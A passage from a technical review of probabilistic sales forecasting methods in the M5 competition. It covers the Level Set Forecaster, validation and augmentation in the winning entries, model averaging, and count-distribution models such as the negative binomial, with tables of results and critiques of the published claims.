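| Low | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
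| High | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 | 1, 0, 5, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If the point forecast for a new day is 0.25, the day belongs to the low group, so the method uses that group's median of zero instead of treating the average, 0.25, as the median. Its quantiles can't be negative unless past sales were, and they can't cross because they all come from the same list of sales. One trained model is enough for any number of quantiles. A retailer that later wants the 0.9 quantile can read it from the existing groups, whereas a team that trains on pinball loss has to train another model.

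The weakness is that the width of the distribution depends only on the size of the point forecast. The two products at the start of this section both average one unit a day, so an accurate model would put them in the same group. If each supplies half the group's rows, 45% of the sales figures are zero, 50% are one and 5% are ten. Both products then get a median of 1 and a 0.975 quantile of 10, although the first never sells more than one unit a day and the second sells nothing on most days. A model trained on pinball loss could distinguish them if its inputs included the variability of recent sales.

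Hasson and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method's estimated probabilities converge to the correct ones if two conditions hold. The point forecasts must converge to true average sales, and cases with almost the same average must have almost the same distribution. The two products above violate the second condition, but the researchers argue from their good empirical results that it holds quite generally in real data.

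The proof uses a minimum group size equal to the square of the natural logarithm of the number of rows, which is about 312 for the 47 million product-store rows in M5. A group of that size would have only one or two sales figures above its 0.995 quantile, so convergence in theory doesn't guarantee good extreme quantiles in practice.

Januschowski and colleagues tested the method on M5 by applying it to the winning entry in the accuracy track. The table gives the weighted quantile loss for product-store sales; a lower loss is better.

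| Forecast | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.835 | 0.975 | 0.995 | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level Set Forecaster | 0.451 | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.218 | 0.086 | 0.356 |
| 1st | 0.444 | 0.699 | 0.687 | 0.585 | 0.182 | 0.055 | 0.336 |
| 2nd | 0.462 | 0.690 | 0.722 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.077 | 0.357 |
| 3rd | 0.467 | 0.747 | 0.695 | 0.591 | 0.193 | 0.074 | 0.354 |
| 4th | 0.449 | 0.713 | 0.711 | 0.613 | 0.193 | 0.062 | 0.347 |
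| 5th | 0.494 | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.591 | 0.204 | 0.068 | 0.361 |

The method's mean loss was about 6% higher than the winner's and 2% higher than the fourth-placed team's, but slightly lower than those of the second- and fifth-placed teams. The researchers had not tuned the method further, so a good point forecast and a generic way of converting it into a distribution were enough to compete with the leading entries at this level.

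The four upper quantiles, which matter most for safety stock, account for about three-quarters of the gap to the winner, and the method had the highest loss in the table at 0.75, 0.975 and 0.995. Mixing products with different variability could cause this, and so could overfitting. If the model's forecasts are closer to actual sales in the training data than on new days, sales within each group vary too little and the upper quantiles are too low.

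The test covers only level 12, which has 8.3% of the weight in the competition, and Januschowski and colleagues call the results preliminary. The researchers who ran the test included all four inventors of the method. The test also doesn't show how much accuracy teams lose by converting a point forecast instead of training on pinball loss, because the Level Set Forecaster and the winning entry started from different models with different inputs. A fair comparison would give both methods the same features and training data and score them at all 12 levels.

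## Which steps around the model improved the forecasts

Many M5 teams used much of the same code as well as the same algorithm. According to *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting* by Wellens, Udenio and Boute, one of the most influential methods in the accuracy track was a public Kaggle notebook that trained a LightGBM model for each store. Im won that track by making minor changes to the notebook and averaging the forecasts from six versions of it. Anyone could run the same notebook, so the algorithm alone can't explain why he finished ahead of the others who used it.

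### Thirteen components of a forecasting system

Bojer makes a similar argument about the uncertainty track. Many contestants used LightGBM or neural networks, with very different results, so the choice of model probably does not explain who did well. He divides a forecasting system into 13 components, only one of which is the model with its loss function, and compares two leading entries on each. The table shows 11 of these components. It leaves out the treatment of outliers and of missing values, for which he lists nothing in either entry.

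| Component | Winners | Entry that Bojer lists as third |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Rolling and weighted averages of sales, calendar | Sales, prices and calendar for the last 28 days |
| Changes to the target | Random rescaling | Power transformation of the totals |
| Training data | No holiday months; weighted sampling | Extra copies of the two most recent years |
| Model | LightGBM with pinball loss | Neural network that outputs a distribution |
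| Forecasting 28 days | Number of days ahead is an input | All 28 days at once |
| Pooling | One model per level and quantile | One model for product-store sales, one for totals |
| Validation | Whole years held back | Four blocks of eight weeks |
| Choice of settings | Random search | Training stops when validation results stop improving |
| Final training | None; uses the models from validation | Only the model for totals is retrained |
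| Combining models | Average over years and random samples | None in the final forecast |
| Final adjustments | Forecasts for levels 1 to 9 made consistent | None listed |

Bojer includes the entry in the last column among the leaders although its final forecast did not average several models, so averaging was apparently not essential. The entry may be the one by Marisaka Mozz, who also used Student's t-distribution for the totals. It can't be the one by Nasios and Vogklis, who came third with a blend of boosted trees and simpler networks.

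The winners forecast 28 days ahead differently from the methods described earlier, by giving one model the number of days ahead as an input. To train such a model, a team copies each row 28 times and pairs the copies with sales one day later, two days later and so on. This would turn the 47 million product-store rows into about 1.3 billion, which may be one reason the winners trained on samples.

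The two entries differ in almost every row of the table, so comparing them can't show which differences mattered.

### Testing on later sales

A team can't tell whether a new feature or setting helps unless it tests the model on sales it has not seen. Nasios and Vogklis believe that choosing representative validation periods was their most important decision, more important than the choice of features or models, but they did not test this.

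Holding back random rows for validation is enough in many machine-learning tasks. With daily sales, though, this can put a Tuesday in the validation data while the Monday before and the Wednesday after stay in the training data. The model then only has to fill a gap, which is much easier than forecasting.

Suppose a product's underlying sales level moves up or down by one unit at random each day. Averaging the levels on the days before and after a given day estimates that day's level with a typical error of 0.7 units. Over a 28-day forecast, the typical error is 3.8 units. A team that tested its model on randomly chosen days could think its forecasts were five times as accurate as they were, and might choose a model that fills gaps well but forecasts badly.

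The usual remedy is to train on one stretch of time and test on the next. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) describes how Arthur75, a contestant in another forecasting competition, did this four times. Arthur75 split the data into six equal blocks, trained on the first two and tested on the third, then trained on the first three and tested on the fourth, and so on. Arthur75 then chose the settings with the lowest average loss across the four tests.

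Such tests can also determine how many trees to use. *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (2023) trained LightGBM on three years of M5 data to forecast the next 28 days, and did this for three periods. It found the number of trees that gave the lowest validation loss in each period, then used the average of the three numbers in the final model.

Nasios and Vogklis also used three periods. Two were the last 28-day blocks before the test period. The third ran from 25 May to 21 June 2015, starting 52 weeks before the test period, so it had the same weekdays and nearly the same dates, and it also included Memorial Day.

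Their average validation error on the accuracy track's measure was 0.549, and their final error was 0.552. They take the small gap as a sign that their method was sound. But the first validation period appears to overlap their training data, as described earlier. Without it the average is 0.559, still close to the final error. The two remaining periods had errors of 0.519 and 0.598, though, so the close match was partly luck. A team that validated on only one of these periods would have had a much worse estimate of its final error.

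### Why the winners held back whole years

The winners, Lainder and Wolfinger, held back one calendar year at a time and trained on the others. According to *Uncertainty 上位の解法*, they also left out the months around the holidays.

Keeping a year together means the model isn't trained on the days on either side of a validation day. It also provides much more evidence than a 28-day block, which has only 28 daily figures for total sales. A year without its holiday months has roughly 300. The extra evidence matters most at the higher levels, which have few series and most of the weight in the score.

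Leaving out the holiday months probably helped in two ways. It created a gap between years, so a 28-day average in the training data was less likely to include sales from the validation year. It also removed Christmas shopping from the data for a model that had to forecast late May and June.

The main objection to this method is that the model trains on later years to forecast earlier ones. A model trained on sales from 2013 and 2015 can estimate the 2014 level more easily than the 2016 level. The winners reduced this problem by leaving out product codes, so their trees could not use the code to match a product to its sales in the years before and after.

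They also set one year aside for a final test. They compared settings by holding back each of the remaining years in turn, then tested the chosen settings on the year set aside. This matters because forecasters often overestimate accuracy by relying on the same scores they used to choose the settings. If 50 settings are equally good and their validation scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1%, the best of them will look about 2.2% better than it is.

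After validation, most teams would retrain the model on all the data. The winners instead used a weighted average of the models from their validation runs. Bojer points out that these models had been tested, unlike a retrained one. The disadvantage is that each was trained without a year of data, and one without the most recent sales.

Later evidence suggests that models can forecast almost as well without frequent retraining. In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) tested individual models and averages of models on M5 product-store sales over a full year. For averages of the most accurate models, quantile loss was no more than about 4% higher without any retraining during the year than with weekly retraining.

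### Rescaling the training data

Boosted trees can't forecast beyond the range of their training data, which is a particular problem when total sales reach a record. The winners dealt with this by multiplying series by random factors before training, which they called range blending. It is a form of augmentation, which means making altered copies of training data.

The table shows the idea for one store on one day, with invented numbers.

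| | Mean of previous 28 days | Sales 7 days before | Weekday | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,200 | 3,900 | Saturday | 4,000 |
| Multiplied by 1.25 | 4,000 | 4,875 | Saturday | 5,000 |
| Multiplied by 0.8 | 2,560 | 3,120 | Saturday | 3,200 |

The target and the features based on sales change by the same factor, and the calendar features stay the same, so Saturday's sales are 25% above the recent average in every row. The trees can therefore learn how much the store would sell on a Saturday if its overall sales reached a level they have never reached before.

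Rescaling also makes it harder for trees to memorize the past. The grand total has only 1,941 days of history. If its 28-day average was between 38,200 and 38,300 units in only one month, a tree could use that range to identify the month and memorize its sales. After random rescaling, rows from many other months fall in the same range, so it no longer identifies a single month. The winners also added random noise to the month number, which blurs the boundary between May and June that fell within the test period.

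The rescaling technique assumes that sales behave the same way at every scale, which is not quite true of individual products. Rescaling a product's sales from one a day to two also doubles the standard deviation. If the variance is always three times the mean, the standard deviation should rise by only 41%, so the rescaled data would make the quantiles too wide. The problem is smaller for totals, because much of their variation comes from things that affect many products at once.

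Range blending is also more useful for the totals, where pooling can't supply examples of higher sales. The winners called it essential for boosted trees trained on little data.

Lainder and Wolfinger present their methods for validation, augmentation and tuning as current best practice, and note that the methods won several competitions, including Kaggle's Covid-19 series. Repeated wins make it less likely that the M5 result was luck. But the methods were used together, so the wins don't show how much rescaling contributed.

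### Why averaging models reduces errors

If one model forecasts 8 units, another forecasts 14 and the store sells 10, the squared errors are 4 and 16, or 10 on average. The average forecast is 11, with a squared error of only 1. This follows from an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

> squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

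Here both forecasts are 3 units from their average, so the error falls by 9. Averaging helps more when the models disagree more, as long as their individual accuracy stays about the same, so averaging two nearly identical LightGBM models brings almost no improvement.

If you average two quantile forecasts, the pinball loss of the result is never higher than the average of their losses, and it is lower only if sales fall between the two forecasts. If both forecasts are too low, averaging them has the same expected loss as picking one at random.

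These rules compare the average with a typical model, not with the best one. Averaging a good model with a bad one can easily be worse than using the good one alone, but a team doesn't know in advance which of its models will be best.

Averaging forecasts can't remove the random variation in sales, so it helps less when that variation is large compared with the models' errors. Suppose a product sells one unit a day on average, with a variance of three, and two models forecast 0.8 and 1.2. Averaging the forecasts lowers the expected squared error from 3.04 to 3.00, or about 1%. Now suppose total sales have a standard deviation of 4% of their mean, and the two forecasts are 4% below and 4% above that mean. Averaging then halves the expected squared error. The M5 score gave most of its weight to totals, so it rewarded averaging more than a test on individual products would.

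### How much averaging gained

Nasios and Vogklis combined LightGBM models for each store, one LightGBM model for all stores, and neural networks built with two software packages, Keras and fastai. They used a weighted geometric average, which multiplies the forecasts and takes a root. With equal weights, forecasts of 2 and 8 give 4, while an ordinary average gives 5. The LightGBM models had 75% of the weight. For the last day, the team left out the Keras networks because they predicted a sudden peak in sales that the team did not believe.

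The table gives the errors on the accuracy track's measure for the two periods that did not overlap the training data.

| Validation period | LightGBM by store | Single LightGBM | Keras | fastai | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1,886–1,913 | 0.641 | 0.671 | 0.577 | 0.631 | 0.519 |
| Days 1,578–1,605 | 0.652 | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.681 | 0.598 |

The blend's error was 10% lower than the best single model's in the first row and 8% lower in the second. The Keras networks were the best single choice in one period and the worst in the other, so choosing one model would have been risky.

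These gains are probably too optimistic, because the team used the same periods to tune its models. They also concern point forecasts, not quantiles.

The team's evidence for the uncertainty track is a plot of its submissions, which shows it rising almost 90 places. A change in rank is less informative than a change in score, because when many teams have similar scores, a small improvement can move an entry past dozens of them. In the accuracy track, Nasios and Vogklis came 21st, but multiplying all their forecasts by 0.97 would have put them first. They could only discover this after seeing the results, but it shows how close many of the leading entries were.

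In Zanotti's test on M5 product-store sales, averaging gave much smaller gains. The table shows selected results, and lower is better on all three measures. The quantile loss is scaled differently than in the competition, so the figures aren't comparable with M5 scores.

| Forecast | Point error | Quantile loss | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.739 | 0.246 | 4.3 |
| LightGBM | 0.755 | 0.247 | 12.3 |
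| Linear regression | 0.760 | 0.269 | 3.2 |
| CatBoost, another boosting program | 0.926 | 0.280 | 2.9 |
| Average of XGBoost and LightGBM | 0.741 | 0.244 | 16.6 |
| Same two plus linear regression and a neural network | 0.743 | 0.241 | 25.7 |
| Average of linear regression and CatBoost | 0.798 | 0.257 | 6.1 |

No average of forecasts had a lower point error than XGBoost alone. The best average had a 2% lower quantile loss but took six times as long to compute. Zanotti's conclusion that averaging consistently improves forecasts is too strong for these results. On a second data set, of weekly online sales, the best average had a 5% lower point error than the best single model but a slightly higher quantile loss.

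In the last row, averaging linear regression and CatBoost, which were both poor at forecasting quantiles, gave better forecasts than either model did alone. The average was still worse than XGBoost alone.

The two tests probably gave different results mostly because they covered different aggregation levels. Zanotti scored only product-store sales, where random variation limits how much any method can improve the forecasts, while Nasios and Vogklis scored all 12 levels.

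The winners' final adjustment was also a form of averaging. They forecast each level separately, so their forecasts for the ten stores did not necessarily add up to their forecast for the total. Reconciliation makes these numbers agree by combining several estimates of the same sales. The winners reconciled their mean forecasts for levels 1 to 9 and adjusted the quantiles to match. Bojer notes that reconciliation often improves accuracy, but he gives no figure for its effect on the winning entry.

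### Removing one step at a time

*A study on Ensemble Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) lists effective validation and averaging among the lessons of M5. But even if many leading entries used a practice, it may not have helped them, since weaker entries may have used it too.

Bojer argues for ablation testing, which machine-learning researchers already use to study neural networks. A researcher removes or changes one component of a complete system, reruns the system and measures how much worse the forecasts become. For the winning entry, Bojer would start with its unusual steps: range blending, weighted sampling, leaving out the holiday months and the final adjustments. His paper does not include results from any such tests.

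An ablation test can mislead if two components do the same job. Range blending and random sampling both make it harder for trees to memorize the training data. Removing either one might do little harm if the other remains, but removing both could ruin the forecasts. Removing a component can also change which settings work best, so a fair test has to retune the system after each removal. One 28-day period is also too short to distinguish a 1% gain from chance.

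*Physics-informed machine learning* includes a partial test of this kind. The Charging Boys, a team in the same competition as Arthur75, averaged an ARIMA model and two boosted-tree models. ARIMA alone had an error of 214, the tree models had 222 and 221, and the average had 210. Adding both tree models to ARIMA therefore lowered the error by about 2%, even though each was worse than ARIMA by itself. The paper's conclusion that every component contributed doesn't follow, because the researchers never averaged only two of the models.

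*Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* reports that its adapted tree model forecast sales at Rossmann, a drugstore chain, less accurately without features that summarized each store's sales history.

### Simpler versions of the leading methods

Wellens and two colleagues at KU Leuven ran something close to an ablation test on part of Im's winning entry, because they wanted to cut the cost of training his ten recursive store models. Im's full entry contained about 660,000 trees. They estimate that computing for a similar system would cost $686,000 a year for a retailer with 1,000 stores and 100,000 products per store.

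In the first test, training one model for each of the three states instead of one for each of the ten stores cut training time by about 70%, because the amount of data per model stayed the same. It also raised the error by about 5%, averaged over five runs with different random numbers.

The researchers then adjusted each state model to its stores. They kept the questions in each tree but recalculated the prediction in each leaf from the last year of each store's sales. This removed the loss of accuracy, and the whole process still took about 25% less time than training the ten original models. Separate questions for each store were therefore unnecessary, but store-specific predictions improved accuracy by about 5%. Part of that 5% may be due to the design of the test, because the state models had no input that identified the store and might have done better with one.

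In *Simplifying tree-based methods for retail sales forecasting with explanatory variables*, the same three researchers (Wellens, Boute and Udenio, 2024) later tested how well a simple tree model can forecast without copying a winning entry. On 4,523 products from a large Belgian retailer, it was substantially more accurate than traditional methods and needed little computing time. Its advantage depended on inputs such as promotions and national events, and on additional feature engineering. They found the same pattern in the M5 data. In simulations, the better forecasts also led to fewer shortages and lower inventory costs.

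*Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* also tested its simpler pipeline, which forecasts product totals and divides them among the stores, on the M5 data. The researchers report that its score would have placed in the top 50 in the competition. Their task was easier than the contestants' because they worked after the contest, when the test data and the leading methods were public. The result still suggests that a team could skip training on the 30,490 most detailed series and remain competitive.

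## Forecasts from explicit models of count data

The sixth-placed team, De Rezende and colleagues, assumed that each day's sales come from a negative binomial distribution, described how its mean moves over time, and took the quantiles from simulated sales. They did not train a model to output quantiles or convert a point forecast into them. Their assumptions specify much of what a boosted-tree model learns from data. The team had to fit only three numbers for each product in each store.

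### A level, a multiplier and a distribution

Two equations describe how the mean of a series moves:

> mean sales on day t: λₜ = zₜ × lₜ
>
> level for the next day: zₜ₊₁ = α × (yₜ ÷ lₜ) + (1 − α) × zₜ

The level z is what the product would sell on an ordinary day. The multiplier l raises or lowers it for the date, and y is the number of units sold. The smoothing factor α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the level follows new sales. Dividing sales by the multiplier keeps the level from rising after every busy Saturday.

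Sales on day t then follow a negative binomial distribution with mean λₜ and variance λₜ × (1 + θ). The number θ measures overdispersion and stays the same for the whole series. The chance of selling nothing is:

> P(0) = [1 ÷ (1 + θ)]^(λ ÷ θ)

Suppose the level is 1.2 units, the Saturday multiplier is 1.25, α is 0.1 and θ is 1. Expected sales are 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 units, with a variance of 3. The table shows the update for two possible Saturdays, assuming Sunday has the same multiplier.

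| | Store sells 5 on Saturday | Store sells none |
|---|---|---|
| Sales ÷ multiplier | 4 | 0 |
| New level | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.48 | 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 |
| Expected sales on Sunday | 1.85 | 1.35 |
| Chance of no sales on Sunday | 28% | 39% |

The team chose α, θ and the final level by trying a grid of values and keeping those that made the past sales most likely. Ralph Snyder and two colleagues published the core of the model in 2012, without seasonal multipliers. De Rezende and colleagues note that this version had done poorly in an earlier test by Kolassa, who blamed the lack of causal factors.

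They therefore added multipliers for the month, the weekday, the day of the month and events such as Easter and the Super Bowl. Each is a ratio, for example a department's average Tuesday sales in one store divided by its average sales on all days. Every product in that department and store gets the same multipliers. If two events fell on the same day, the team used only the one with the larger past effect. It also raised any multiplier below 0.01 to 0.01, so that no multiplier could reduce a forecast to zero.

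Estimating these ratios by department removes a lot of noise. For a product with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 3, the average over all 277 Tuesdays in the data has a standard error of about 7% of the mean. A department in one store has 436 products on average, and if their sales vary independently, the standard error falls to about 0.3%. But this method gives every product in a department the same weekly pattern, even if one sells mostly at weekends and another does not.

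The team built the multipliers by hand from its experience in supply chains and had little time to test alternatives. It left out prices and stock-outs, and the model can't forecast a product without a sales history. But anyone can read a multiplier and change it, for example if a store plans to close on a certain day.

### Simulating four weeks

The equations give a distribution for the next day only. To forecast further ahead, the team drew a random number of sales for the first day, updated the level as if those sales had happened, drew the second day's sales from the new distribution, and continued to day 28. It repeated this 10,000 times for each series and took each day's quantiles from the results, about 50 of which lie above the 0.995 quantile. More simulations brought little improvement.

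The simulated paths spread out because a lucky first week raises the level for the weeks that follow. If the multipliers are constant, the variance h days ahead is:

> variance = λ × (1 + θ) × [1 + α² × (h − 1)]

In the example, the variance grows from 3 on the first day to 3.81 on the last. With α at 0.05 instead of 0.1, it reaches only 3.2.

De Rezende and colleagues write that the model works for arbitrarily long horizons and that long-run demand returns to a constant level, but the published equations support neither claim. Nothing in them pulls the level back towards an average, and because the level can't fall below zero, more and more simulated paths would eventually get stuck close to zero. This is unimportant over four weeks, but it would spoil a forecast covering several years.

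### Three distributions with the same mean

The choice of distribution affects some quantiles much more than others. The table compares three distributions for a product that sells 1.5 units a day on average.

| Distribution | Variance | Chance of no sales | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.835 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1.5 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Negative binomial | 3 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
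| Zero-inflated Poisson | 3 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The zero-inflated Poisson assumes that the product can't sell on some days, here 40% of them, perhaps because the shelf is empty. On the other days, sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.5. The negative binomial uses one distribution for every day. Its extra zeros come from the same wide variation that produces its long upper tail, so it puts more probability than the zero-inflated Poisson on very high sales.

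The three lowest quantiles are zero in all three cases. The Poisson and the negative binomial agree on six of the nine quantiles, including these three, although the negative binomial has twice the variance. If sales really follow the negative binomial, submitting the Poisson quantiles gives an expected pinball loss about 8% above the minimum. About half of the excess comes from the 0.25 quantile, where the Poisson forecast is 1 instead of 0.

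### Adding up the stores

The team produced each path for a product's total sales by summing one simulated path from each of the ten stores, day by day. Calendar effects are correctly aligned across stores, since the multipliers for a Saturday apply in every store, but the random parts are independent because the team drew them separately for each store.

Suppose the product above sells in ten stores. The simulated total has a mean of 15 and a variance of 30. If the random parts of any two stores' sales have a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is 57. Total sales would then exceed the forecast 0.975 quantile on about 8% of days instead of 2.5%, and the expected loss would be about 4% too high.

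A correlation of 0.1 would explain less than half of the fall in the team's lead over exponential smoothing (ETS) between level 12 and level 10. A stronger correlation could explain all of it, but the team did not publish a test. Drawing a random shock for each product that affects all stores at once would be one remedy, and it would need only one more fitted number.

The team fitted the model directly to the large totals, where assuming independence would have done much more harm. It attributed its weaker results there to the negative binomial distribution, but that explanation is doubtful. If the company sells 40,000 units a day with a standard deviation of 4%, the variance is 64 times the mean, and a negative binomial with that variance is nearly normal. The model's simple treatment of the mean is a more likely cause. The level has no trend, and the multipliers can't represent interactions,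 such as a payday that matters more at the weekend.

### Static models of the same sales

Kolassa tested how well count distributions forecast without a moving level. He fitted each distribution once to a series' entire history and used the same quantiles for all 28 days. He also took quantiles directly from past sales, with and without separating the weekdays. The table shows the weighted scaled pinball loss at four levels, with the sixth-placed team for comparison.

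| Forecast | Level 1 (all sales) | Level 9 (department in a store) | Level 10 (product) | Level 12 (product in a store) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical quantiles | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.387 | 0.312 |
| Historical quantiles by weekday | 0.507 | 0.439 | 0.378 | 0.310 |
| Poisson | 1.074 | 0.813 | 0.529 | 0.360 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 1.074 | 0.808 | 0.460 | 0.327 |
| Negative binomial | 3.034 | 1.635 | 0.594 | 0.349 |
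| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 3.034 | 0.577 | 0.396 | 0.312 |
| De Rezende and colleagues | 0.081 | 0.175 | 0.304 | 0.264 |

None of the static fitted distributions forecast better than the quantiles of past sales on the same weekday. At level 12, the sixth-placed team's loss was 15% lower than that of these weekday quantiles and 24% lower than that of the static negative binomial. The team also used a negative binomial, so its gain over the static model came from its moving level and multipliers.

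At level 1, the weekday quantiles had more than six times the team's loss. Walmart's total sales grew over the five years, so quantiles from the whole history are too low and too far apart. The Poisson also uses an out-of-date average, but its range is too narrow, because it implies a standard deviation of only 200, or 0.5%, for 40,000 units.

The negative binomial's poor score of 3.034 at level 1 is probably due to unstable fitting software, though Kolassa did not investigate this. A negative binomial with the same mean and variance as past sales should have scored about as well as the historical quantiles, so the score is weak evidence against the distribution itself.

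Allowing for extra zeros lowered the negative binomial's loss at level 12 from 0.349 to 0.312. This may mean that many products have real zero-inflation, but it could also be a side effect of the static model. If a store did not sell a product for several months, a static model needs extra zeros to account for the gap, while in a model with a moving level, the level falls and later recovers. Kolassa also fitted the two versions by different methods, which may explain some of the difference.

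ARIMA beat all of these static models at level 12, although it assumes a normal distribution, which is clearly wrong for slow sellers. This probably had a limited effect on its score because the scoring gives more weight to products with high dollar sales, many of which sell every day.

### Separating the level from the distribution

Later experiments changed the level and the distribution separately. In *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*, Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025) fitted a Gaussian process, combined with a negative binomial or a Tweedie distribution, to each of 29,003 intermittent M5 series. A Gaussian process lets the level follow any smooth curve and measures the uncertainty in that curve. Damato and colleagues divided each loss by the loss of historical quantiles on the training data, so these figures are not comparable with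 M5 scores.

| Forecast | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical quantiles | 1.88 | 1.74 | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| Moving level, negative binomial | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| Moving level, Tweedie | 1.79 | 1.46 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Moving level, simplified Tweedie | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.30 | 1.23 | 1.37 |

Replacing historical quantiles with a negative binomial distribution with a moving level lowered the loss by 5% at the median and by 18% at the 0.9 quantile. Switching from the negative binomial to a Tweedie distribution then changed the loss by less than 3% at every quantile. The historical quantiles were already well calibrated above the 0.8 quantile, with sales at or below them about as often as they should be. The moving level improved on them by raising the quantiles when sales were strong and lowering them when sales were weak.

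The last row uses the distribution implied by LightGBM's Tweedie loss, which leaves out a factor that depends on actual sales and fixes the dispersion at 1. These simplifications don't change which mean fits best when the dispersion is constant, so the loss works well for point forecasts. But the simplified distribution's tails are too short, and its loss at the 0.99 quantile was 18% higher than the full Tweedie distribution's. A team that trained LightGBM on the Tweedie loss therefore couldn't rely on the implied distribution for its quantiles.

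*fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) tested a close relative of the sixth-placed model on 280 M5 series and two 28-day periods. The tested model combines exponential smoothing with a negative binomial distribution but has no seasonal multipliers. The table compares it with historical quantiles and with a model that also follows changes in sales but assumes a normal distribution.

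| Forecast | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.835 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical quantiles | 0.631 | 0.769 | 0.716 | 0.276 | 0.078 |
| Moving level, negative binomial | 0.575 | 0.651 | 0.617 | 0.264 | 0.101 |
| Moving level, normal | 0.653 | 0.776 | 0.703 | 0.338 | 0.200 |

The normal model's point forecasts were only 1% less accurate than those of the negative binomial model, but its loss was 19% higher at the 0.75 quantile and about twice as high at the 0.995 quantile. Using the wrong distribution cancelled almost all of the model's gain from following changes in sales. A reasonable count distribution is therefore essential for slow sellers, although the choice among reasonable ones matters much less.

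In the extreme tail, the moving level forecast less well than historical quantiles. Its loss at the 0.995 quantile was 29% higher, though this difference barely affects the M5 score. After a quiet month, the smoothed level is low and the fitted distribution gives a sudden large sale a very low probability, while the full history still contains the large sales of earlier years. A shop that wants to run out of stock on only one day in 200 might do better with historical quantiles, which are also simpler.

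On two other data sets, historical quantiles were about as good as exponential smoothing, even at the middle quantiles. One covers 84 months of demand for Royal Air Force spare parts, where 90% of the values are zero, and the other covers only 24 months of demand for car parts. Series this short or this sparse give little evidence of whether the level has changed, so a model that adjusts to changes in the level mostly responds to noise.

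### Letting the spread vary too

In the sixth-placed model, the overdispersion θ is constant within each series. Ziel used a regression with separate equations for the mean and the spread, so a weekend, for example, could affect both. He warns that the spread is harder to estimate because it depends on the mean. If the forecast of the mean is badly wrong, the model of the spread is useless, so its equation should usually be simpler than the one for the mean.

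He sorted the 3,049 products into 100 clusters with similar sales patterns and fitted one regression to each cluster, using the last two years of data. The inputs included past sales of the product in the same store and in other stores, rolling averages, sales a year earlier, the weekday, and codes for the product and the store. A typical cluster had 28 products, and each of its equations had about 80 coefficients. A penalty called the lasso set unhelpful coefficients to zero. The regressions did not use prices, holidays or food-stamp days.

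Ziel repeated this with seven distributions. The table shows how much each lowered the average pinball loss for product-store sales compared with ARIMA, and the share of products for which it fitted the training data best.

| Distribution | Gain over ARIMA | Share of products it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 8.4% | 35.5% |
| Poisson | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| Generalized Poisson | 7.9% | 29.2% |
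| Zero-inflated Poisson | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| Geometric | 2.9% | 0% |
| Waring | −3.8% | 29.6% |
| Double Poisson | −3.9% | 0% |
| Best-fitting distribution for each cluster | 10.5% | |

The Poisson was almost as good as the negative binomial, although it fitted best for almost no products. This is partly because the two distributions share so many quantiles at low sales, and probably also because Ziel's model explains some of the overdispersion through the mean. If a product's mean is 1 on half of all days and 2 on the other half, and sales are Poisson each day, the variance over all days is 1.75, higher than the mean of 1.5. A Poisson regression that predicts the daily mean can represent this extra variance, unlike a single Poisson distribution with a fixed mean.

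The fit and the loss are also different measures, because Ziel judged the fit by likelihood, with a penalty for extra coefficients. Likelihood penalizes short tails as heavily as logarithmic loss does, so the Poisson's short tail worsens its fit much more than its score in this test.

The Waring distribution, which has a heavier tail than the negative binomial, was worse than ARIMA overall but fitted best for almost 30% of products. Choosing a distribution for each cluster lowered the loss by another 2% compared with the negative binomial alone. The gain is small for fitting seven models instead of one, but it suggests that no single distribution suits every product.

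Ziel concludes from the zero-inflated Poisson's 5.7% that only about 6% of products have significant zero-inflation, and that overdispersion explains the remaining zeros. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because none of the seven distributions combined extra zeros with overdispersion. A product with both would probably have counted as only overdispersed, and Kolassa's results at level 12 don't rule out such products.

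The comparison with ARIMA has another problem. Ziel writes his equations for forecasts one day ahead, with the previous day's sales as an input, and does not explain how he produced forecasts for the rest of the 28 days. If he used actual sales from the test period as inputs, his regressions had information that the ARIMA benchmark lacked.

The formula for the sixth-placed model gives an idea of how much this could matter. With α at 0.1, the standard deviation of the forecast errors is about 6% lower one day ahead than on an average day of a 28-day forecast. With α at 0.05, it is less than 2% lower. A mismatch could therefore account for from a fifth to most of the 8.4% gain. The comparison among the seven distributions is more reliable, because they all had the same inputs.

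### One network with two distributions

DeepAR users choose the type of distribution the network outputs. Januschowski and colleagues ran it on the M5 data, first with the default Student's t-distribution and then with a negative binomial. The table gives the weighted quantile loss for product-store sales. This loss is on a different scale from the competition's score.

| Forecast | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.835 | 0.975 | 0.995 | Mean of all nine |
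|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR, Student's t | 0.075 | 0.458 | 0.766 | 0.821 | 0.754 | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.440 |
| DeepAR, negative binomial | 0.061 | 0.450 | 0.705 | 0.699 | 0.600 | 0.202 | 0.074 | 0.347 |
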